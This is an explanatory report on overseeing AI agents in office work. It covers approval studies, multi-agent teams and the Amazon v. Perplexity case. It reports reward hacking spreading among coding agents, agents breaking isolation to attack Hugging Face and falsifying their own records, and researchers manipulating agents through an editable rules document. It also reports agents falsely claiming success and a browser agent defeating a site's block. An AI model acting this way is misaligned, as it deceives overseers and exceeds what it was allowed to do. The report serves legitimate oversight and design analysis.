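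The opposing view is that constant approval requests train people to click yes, so software should handle the routine ones and leave people to focus on the few that matter. The main evidence is an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

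Adding the testers' judgment to auto mode would have helped very little, because they caught only six commands that auto mode missed. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. The testers were also working on a practice project and had little to lose, so people may well be more careful with their own files. But that doesn't explain why the testers got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

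People did much better in a study closer to office work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. People asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these overreaches. They probably did better than Anthropic's testers because the approval requests were in plain language and more than a third of them were worth refusing, whereas in real work a harmful request may come after a hundred harmless ones.

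A second group in Yan's study saw only the ten actions that a reviewing model had passed on to them. These included all seven that went too far, but people blocked those seven only 53.9% of the time. They spent an average of about 12 seconds per request, compared with eight in the first group, so fewer requests may have made people more attentive without improving their decisions. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people, for example, let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome.

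A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked the least. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked about.

Problems are even harder to notice when the agent's work looks normal. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do tasks such as answering email and choosing a job candidate with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. With only a warning at the start, people noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases. An alert that interrupted them at the suspicious moment raised this to 25%.

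Showing people more of the agent's work doesn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports on three groups of 12 people who checked the work of an agent that used a browser. One person accepted a food order because the agent's log listed three added items, although the cart contained only two. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but didn't make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

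A person's time may be better spent reviewing the plan before the agent starts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to act. Some of those rejections may reflect taste more than danger, but there's other evidence for planning. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based methods, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping the ones that remained.

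Together, the studies support automated review for routine actions, with a few plainly worded questions for a person. They also suggest that neither is enough for actions that could do serious damage. A fixed limit, such as the read-only access that dots have during proactive research, works even when nobody is paying attention.

### From code to office work

Programmers can run tests on an agent's code, an advantage that bookkeepers mostly lack. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the tests don't catch an error. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed a mistake that made a test fail. When the faulty code passed the tests, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks, and they were highly confident in 79% of the cases they missed.

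The people who caught these hidden errors spent nearly 11 minutes on the task, compared with about six for those who missed them. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught half of the hidden errors that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That comparison is weak evidence because it involves few people, but it suggests that seeing one visible mistake won't keep a bookkeeper careful for months.

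Most errors in office work are hidden. For example, no test fails when the agent writes to the wrong person named Hartley. The agent's own report can't replace a test, either. *CURA* (2026) reports that the agent claimed success at the end of 64 of 71 failed tasks on the OSWorld desktop test.

Automated review doesn't fill this gap. As with dots, the reviewer can't object to a reminder for a paid invoice without a record of the payment. A reviewer designed like Claude Code's would never see that record, because the software doesn't show the reviewer what the agent has read.

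Mistakes in office work are also harder to reverse than edits to code. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took through its programming interface were irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action was emailing a customer, which is the invoice agent's whole job.

The bookkeeper therefore needs something to check the reminders against. They could approve a single list showing each customer's due date, latest payment and most recent message, instead of approving six emails one at a time. Ordinary code can fill in the dates and payments from the accounts, so those entries don't depend on the agent reading the accounts correctly. Hartley's payment would then appear beside the proposed reminder.

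The firm can also test whether the bookkeeper is reading the list. Once a month, a colleague could add a customer who has already paid, with sending blocked for that entry so that the customer doesn't get a wrong reminder. If the bookkeeper approves the entry, the firm knows that its approval step isn't working.

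## Agents working with other agents: what coordination adds and what spreads

A firm can divide the invoice job among several agents and have them check each other's work. At the launch of Grok Bot, SpaceXAI described employees who run many bots in parallel, with a "chief of staff" bot managing specialists for the inbox, expenses and recruiting. In controlled tests, teams of agents have done much better than a single agent on some jobs and much worse on others. Agents can also copy each other's bad shortcuts.

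### Four ways to share a job

Products often combine several ways of coordinating agents. In one of these, a coordinator agent splits up the job, gives each part to another agent and combines the results. It can check each result before using it, but a mistake in its instructions may affect the whole team.

Agents can also send each other direct messages to hand over work or ask a question. This is quick, but no other agent sees what the two have agreed. In a group chat, every agent can read every message, so any of them can correct a mistake. But each message takes up space in every agent's context.

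Agents that share files or accounts can work together without exchanging messages. For example, one of Grok Bot's bots can save a list on their shared computer, and another can open it an hour later. The second bot may not have information about which bot wrote the list or whether it's complete.

### Three agents and one list of debtors

Suppose the design firm uses three agents. One lists the overdue invoices from the accounts, one searches the mailbox for messages about them, and one writes the reminders.

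The accounts agent reads "Hartley & Sons Ltd." but shortens the name to "Hartley" in its list. The mailbox agent searches for "Hartley," opens the recent messages from Hartley Interiors, and reports that nobody has mentioned a payment. Jo Hartley wrote last week that the payment had gone out, but the writing agent can't open the accounts or the mailbox to check, so it drafts Jo a polite reminder.

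A single agent could have made the same mistake, but it would have had the full name and the emails in one context. Agents in a team have to summarize what they've learned in messages to each other, and details get lost. The firm can reduce this loss by having the agents include the invoice number, the customer number and a link to each relevant email. Ordinary code can then reject any handover that lacks them.

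An agent may notice and correct an error it receives, so errors don't always grow as they pass through a team. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how individual agents responded to flawed input and used the results to predict how errors would move through a team. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. The tests used knowledge and reasoning questions, but the design firm could run a similar check by putting a paid invoice on the list and seeing whether any of the three agents flags it.

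### Which jobs gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Every arrangement had the same tools and a matched computing budget, so a team couldn't do better just by using more computing.

The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, all four kinds of team beat a single agent by 57% to 81%. With a coordinator, the average success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. These tasks are easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at operations.

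On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. In one case, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

On the benchmark closest to office work, which covers common business tasks, the effect of using a team ranged from an 11% loss to a 6% gain. The average effect across all six benchmarks was a 0.3% loss.

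The invoice job is therefore probably best divided by customer or client, not by step. Three agents that each do one step have to wait for each other's summaries. An accounting practice with 50 client firms could instead give each agent its own group of clients, so that one agent has all the facts about each client.

Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent's success rate passed about 45%. This rule fit 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in programming and system administration, but its statistical support weakened once the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Today's models can do more on their own, so if the pattern still holds, fewer jobs now need a team.

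Newer studies also give mixed results. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) compares three-agent teams with single agents on math problems, with the same cap on model calls. The team did better than the single agent when both ran on gpt-oss-120b, but significantly worse when both ran on gemma-4-31B-it. A firm that changes its model therefore needs to test the team again.

*The More the Better* (2026) studies a task closer to bookkeeping, comparing one agent that makes six checks on a short financial document with three agents that make two checks each. According to the paper, a review that catches more errors may also raise more false alarms, and whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. At the design firm, a false alarm might take the bookkeeper a minute to dismiss, while a missed payment means apologizing to a customer, so the firm should accept quite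 a few false alarms.

Adding agents to a team also stops being useful at some point. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in tests of building applications, each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. This result measures efficiency and doesn't show which team size produces the best applications.

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work. For chasing one small firm's invoices, that is a single agent.

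### What a coordinator catches

The table gives averages from Kim and colleagues' study:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Extra work from errors (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, answers simply joined | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that discuss the task directly | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| A coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
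| A coordinator plus direct messages | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column shows the researchers' estimate, based on records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. They left 63% of tasks unfinished, compared with 53.4% for single agents, or about 1.2 times as many.

Teams with a coordinator did less of this extra work than any other kind of team. Coordinators were especially good at catching omissions, where an agent ignores a fact the team has already established. The omission rate was 8.3% with a coordinator and about 16% to 25% with a single agent. A coordinator that had seen the full customer name might have caught the confusion over the two Hartleys. But on average, teams with a coordinator completed no more tasks than a single agent and took almost four times as many turns.

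Giving a team stronger workers may improve it more than giving it a stronger coordinator. In web-browsing tests that mixed strong and weak models, teams with strong workers did better than teams with a strong coordinator in all three model families. A coordinator also can't correct a mistake it would make itself, as Anthropic found when the shop's supervising agent shared the blind spots of the agent it supervised.

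### How cheating spread among coding agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents copy each other's cheating. The study consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Vaid preregistered every experiment, fixing its design and predictions before running it.

Each agent got a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Its instructions were not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

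An agent cheated if, for example, its code recognized the input in the faulty test and returned the wrong answer the test required. Software flagged suspicious submissions, and language models then read them to confirm the cheating. The models were not told which version of the experiment each submission came from.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, and an automatic check labeled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

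In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of team members cheated. The team's instructions forbade cheating, but they also said that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, and Vaid traced the cheating to that sentence. Single agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

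### Rejections and warnings

Many agents still cheated after an earlier cheat had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may act as permission, and that agents can also learn a working method from the record. Both probably contribute, because agents copied more when a cheat was labeled "accepted," but many also copied one that the system had clearly rejected.

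Warnings worked best before the system marked the cheat as accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the same cheat was marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents each and planted in each network one agent that cheated in every round. Every agent could see the latest code from six neighbors, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Cheating was far more common among agents that had a cheater as a neighbor (44%) than among the others (2%). When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share of agents cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

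The cheating didn't always continue. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a smaller experiment, where agents moved on to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each job may be an easy way to keep cheating from carrying over.

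About 80% of the agents in the study ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline figures mostly describe that model. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat, and 86% cheated when it held one. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

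### Six agents with email and chat accounts

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a setting more like an office. They ran six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, memory and access to Discord, a group chat service. Over two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are no longer among the strongest models.

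One researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question, and nobody told them when to stop. The exchange lasted at least nine days, and one agent set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

Another researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules in an online document that the researcher could still edit. After the researcher added harmful rules, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the document to another agent unprompted, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent without approaching it.

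Agents can share warnings in the same way. One agent refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another agreed to it. The first then told the second that the request looked like manipulation, and the second said it would stop complying with such requests.

Agreement between agents can also create false confidence. Two agents received an email claiming that someone had taken over their owner's email and Discord accounts. They correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, and then took each other's agreement as further proof. A thief in control of the account would have given the same answer. Similarly, if two invoice agents rely on the same outdated list of payments, the second agent's agreement adds little evidence.

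Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of what can go wrong, so their study doesn't show how often such failures happen. They also gave the agents much more freedom than a sensible firm would, including the ability to run any command.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known case of agents working together without permission happened in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

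An unintended fault in the test made some tasks impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those given these tasks. The attack seems to have been meant mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Agents joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

They were also well organized. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls this a "sprawling hierarchy." Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Coordination let the agents do things none could have done alone, but nobody had approved the purpose they were working toward.

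In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and didn't have all of the agents' messages. To analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The main findings are still convincing, but the numbers are estimates.

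### From the laboratory to an office team

These findings don't establish that 94% of office agents will cheat if they see another agent do it. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with tests that agents couldn't pass honestly, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The agents at OpenAI were taking a hacking test. An office agent, by contrast, can chase most invoices honestly and ask the bookkeeper if it gets stuck.

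However, office systems sometimes require information that an agent can't honestly provide. Suppose the firm's agents share a task list that accepts a reminder only if it includes the date an agent checked for payment. The bank's website is down, so one agent enters today's date without checking, and the list marks the reminder as complete. The other agents can now see a shortcut that the system has accepted. Vaid's results don't show whether they would copy it, but the situation is similar enough for the firm to guard against it. With Grok Bot, an agent could also save the shortcut in a skill, which the user's other bots could then follow.

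Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. At the design firm, ordinary code could look up the payment separately before the list marks a reminder complete. The list should also accept "couldn't check" as an answer. It would make sense to hide rejected entries from the agents, although Vaid hasn't tested whether this stops the copying.

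The firm also needs to test its agents together. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) warns that an operator can't predict from tests of a single agent how a team running on the same model will behave. If each agent stays strictly within its own role, the team can miss a safety goal that isn't part of any role.

### Who answers for a fault between two agents

In the Hartley example, the mailbox agent searched for the name it received, and the writing agent wrote to everyone on its list. Each followed its instructions, but no agent was assigned to check that the name and the emails belonged to the same customer.

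Conflicting instructions can cause similar faults. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none had any information about the others. Anthropic based the experiment on behavior it had seen in real deployments. In an office, the sales manager's agent might give Hartley & Sons two more weeks to pay while the bookkeeper's agent sends the company a payment reminder. Better models might detect the conflict sooner, but a person still has to decide which instruction to follow.

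Shapira and colleagues ask who is to blame when an agent causes harm. The candidates they list are the person who made the request, the agent's owner and the companies that built the software and the model. They argue that responsibility becomes even harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's.

Jo Hartley deals with the design firm, so the firm has to apologize and correct the mistake, whatever a court might decide about legal responsibility. Within the firm, whoever divided up the job should answer for anything the parts don't cover. If each agent has a different owner, all three owners can truthfully say that their own agent worked correctly, so the firm should name one person as the owner of the whole process, from the list of debtors to the sent reminder.

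That person needs a record of every handover, showing what one agent sent and what the next one received. Other software should keep this record where the agents can't edit it. Each agent should also have its own account, so that the logs show which of the three did what.

It's harder to settle who is responsible when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose the agent that handles bills for Hartley & Sons asks the design firm's agent for a 10% discount. The design firm's agent agrees, and nobody at either company finds out until the payment arrives. Each company could reasonably say that its agent was only doing its job. The design firm can avoid this dispute by not letting its agent agree to changes and stating in every reminder that only the bookkeeper can change the amount due.

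## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether a user's permission is enough

An agent that signs in to another company's website has its user's permission but may not have the website owner's. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped inside customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had asked the agent to do this, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. An appeals court has since sided with Perplexity, but its reasoning may not protect agents that run in the cloud.

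### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant, in July 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed in support of Perplexity, explains how the Assistant works. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant reads the page and sends information about it, with the user's request, to Perplexity's servers, which choose the next action. The password and session cookie stay on the user's computer. According to the brief, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

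*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives the company's version of events. In August 2025, Amazon noticed that Comet's agent was presenting itself as Google Chrome and asked Perplexity to identify the agent. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block.

Amazon sued on November 4 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

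### The owner of the site and the owner of the account

Amazon argues that because it owns the computers, it can decide which software accesses them, even when that software uses a customer's account. It can only do this if agents identify themselves. Kaba's letter connects identification to security, since Amazon can't watch for hijacked agents that look like ordinary customers. That worry was reasonable, because researchers had already published attacks on Comet.

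Perplexity sees the Assistant as the customer's employee. In a statement quoted by CX Dive, it accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor." On this view, a customer who may send a person to a shop should also be able to send software, and the shop shouldn't choose which software. Otherwise, a site could shut out any tool that finds its customers a better deal.

Amazon has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It took in $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, and an agent that goes straight to a product skips the ads. But Perplexity's argument doesn't explain why the assistant had to look like Chrome. Comet is built on the same open-source software as Chrome, which might excuse the resemblance, but a new version that defeats a block is harder to excuse.

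### Why a password didn't settle earlier cases

Amazon relied mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states. Power ran a website that brought a person's social networks together, and its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts. When Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its internet addresses, Power switched to new ones. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn its own.

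The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box. If the borrower arrives at the bank with a shotgun and the bank bans them, the key doesn't entitle them to come back. Similarly, a password shows that the account holder agreed, but the website's owner can still refuse access.

Perplexity's supporters relied on later cases that read the hacking law more narrowly. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that copying profiles that anyone can see without a password probably isn't unauthorized access. That supports Perplexity's access to Amazon's product pages, but not to a customer's order history. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), about a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to search, the Supreme Court treated access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity could therefore argue that it had never entered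 Amazon's computers.

### The injunction and the appeal

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney followed *Power Ventures* and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon." She barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of the site and ordered the company to destroy the customer data it had obtained. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold during the appeal, so it never took effect.

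At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity," which then goes in, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. On August 4, he and the two other judges held instead that the Assistant is a tool, that the law applies to people and companies, and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon with the tool's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions didn't, by itself, count as entering Amazon's servers (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The California claim failed for the same reason.

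The court also worried about customers, who under Amazon's theory could face criminal liability for using an agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Courts are supposed to read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor.

The judges therefore didn't decide whether a customer's permission outweighs a site's refusal. The law firm ZwillGen notes that they never addressed whether Perplexity acted without authorization. *Power Ventures* remains good law, and a footnote in the new ruling says Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

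Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on September 10. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence about its own servers contradicted. The August ruling concerned only the evidence the judges had then, so new evidence about the servers could matter a great deal. The amended complaint relies more on contract law, as does Amazon's block on Meta's Muse, which began on September 20.

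### Agents whose browser is in the cloud

The August ruling depended on Comet running on the customer's computer. Grok Bot, Muse and dots run their browsers on the provider's servers, so the provider's computers contact the site directly. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies that operate agents to avoid such direct connections, but a cloud agent can hardly avoid them.

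A provider could still argue that the user is in charge wherever the browser runs. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a copyright case about video recorders that a cable company kept on its own premises. The court held that customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. That argument works better for a single purchase than for an always-on agent, which may sign in at six on a Monday morning without anyone pressing a button.

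### How a site recognizes an agent

Every browser sends a line of text called a user-agent string, which gives its name and version. This is the line Amazon says Comet copied from Chrome. Any software can send any string, so sites look for other signs too:

- The internet address may belong to a data center, where few human customers do their shopping.
- Some automation tools set a flag in the browser that a page can read.
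- Details such as fonts, screen size and the way the browser sets up an encrypted connection may not match the browser it claims to be.
- The pointer may jump straight to each button, or the clicks may come at very regular intervals.

Any of these clues can be wrong. A person using an employer's network may appear to be in a data center, and someone who navigates by keyboard may never move the pointer. A local agent like Comet is harder to spot than a cloud agent because it shares its owner's computer and internet address.

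Web Bot Auth, which the Internet Engineering Task Force began working on in 2025, lets a site identify an agent by a digital signature instead of guessing. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its own website. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the signature covers the name of the site it's visiting and an expiry time. The site checks the signature with the published key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests in a similar way in 2025.

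A valid signature proves that the request came from software with access to the operator's key. An impostor can copy OpenAI's name but not its signature. But the signature doesn't identify the bookkeeper or show what the bookkeeper allowed. If a prompt injection takes over the agent, its requests will still have valid signatures. A request without a signature might come from a person or from an agent posing as one.

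Signatures also make agents easier to block, which gives agent companies a reason not to use them. If Comet had signed its requests, Amazon could have blocked them all without affecting anyone else. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, argued in its brief that a bot that gets access by misidentifying itself isn't authorized. That seems right as a rule against deception, but agents that identify themselves accurately still need some protection from sites that block them only to limit competition.

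### Signing in to a customer's website

Suppose Hartley & Sons has a website where suppliers upload invoices and see when they'll be paid. The design firm's agent could sign in as the bookkeeper and check on the missing payment.

The August ruling protected the company that made the agent. It does little to protect the design firm, which is the user and therefore, under the court's reasoning, the one who accesses the site. If Hartley writes to say that it doesn't allow agents and the firm keeps sending one, the firm will be in much the same position as Power. Even without such a letter, the site's terms may ban automated visits or shared logins.

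A lawsuit over a few payment dates is unlikely, but Hartley could close the firm's account, which would make it even harder to get paid. The bookkeeper can avoid this by asking Hartley for written permission and, if possible, a separate login for the agent. The same precaution applies to a supplier's ordering site.

The firm should also instruct the agent to stop at any message that refuses access and report it. Anthropic's models have sometimes worked around such limits, and getting around a block is a large part of the case against the defendant in both *Power Ventures* and Amazon's complaint. It would therefore be a bad idea to move the agent's traffic to the bookkeeper's computer to avoid being recognized.

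### When an agent's click binds the firm

An agent that has signed into a website may also enter into contracts there. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under it, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did, and a program can also form a contract with a person. According to the official commentary, the program is a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results.

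So if the bookkeeper wants five boxes of paper and the agent orders 50, the firm has probably bought 50. The act lets an individual cancel some mistaken orders if the seller's system gave no chance to correct the error and the buyer reports it promptly and hasn't benefited from the goods. This rule covers an individual's own mistake, such as typing an extra zero, but doesn't clearly cover a mistake by their software. It also doesn't help if the site showed a confirmation page, even if the agent clicked through it in a second.

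Ordinary contract law offers some further protection. If a firm of six people orders 5,000 boxes, the supplier should realize that something is wrong, and a court may refuse to enforce the order. Asking suppliers to put a spending limit on the agent's account would be much cheaper than going to court.

The same law applies if the design firm's agent grants Hartley's agent a discount. The firm can't escape the agreement just because no person saw it. The firm might still have an older defense, since in many states a promise to accept less than an undisputed debt isn't binding unless the debtor gives something in return.

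The outcome is less clear when an attacker causes the order through a prompt injection. A separate federal law on electronic signatures protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. The firm could argue that the order was the attacker's. The supplier would answer that the firm chose to give the agent a login and let it read emails from strangers.

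### Blaming the AI

Under a California law in effect since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the invoice agent sends Jo Hartley's payment history to a stranger, the firm can't defend itself by saying the agent decided to do it.

The law doesn't make the firm automatically liable. Hartley would still have to prove the rest of the claim, and the firm could argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. A firm that used a view-only login, tested the agent and kept records would have a stronger defense than one that gave the agent the bookkeeper's password without testing it or keeping records.

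A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of getting his ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund. According to the tribunal's summary, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

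The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't.

*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave bad information; it couldn't spend money or change records. But the reasoning fits an invoice agent well. If the agent sends a reminder with the wrong amount, the customer can't be expected to know that software wrote it and nobody checked it.

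### Where European law differs

For payment accounts, the European Union has largely answered the question that the Ninth Circuit left open. Under rules that have applied since 2018, a customer can let a licensed company read an online payment account or start a payment from it. The bank can't require a contract with that company, and it can refuse access only for objective reasons, such as suspected fraud. The company must identify itself to the bank.

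This is a sensible compromise between Amazon's position and Perplexity's, because the customer's permission counts and the visitor has to identify itself. But an office agent that signs in with the bookkeeper's bank password gains these rights only if its provider is licensed.

The EU's Digital Markets Act separately requires Amazon's marketplace to give customers, and any third party they authorize, continuous access to the data their activity generates. A European customer could therefore let an outside company collect their order history, but this rule doesn't require Amazon to let an agent place orders.

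The EU also treats liability differently. Its new Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. However, only individuals can claim, and only for personal injury, damaged property or lost private data. If an agent orders 50 boxes of paper by mistake or pays the wrong supplier, a European firm still has to rely on its contracts and its own country's law.
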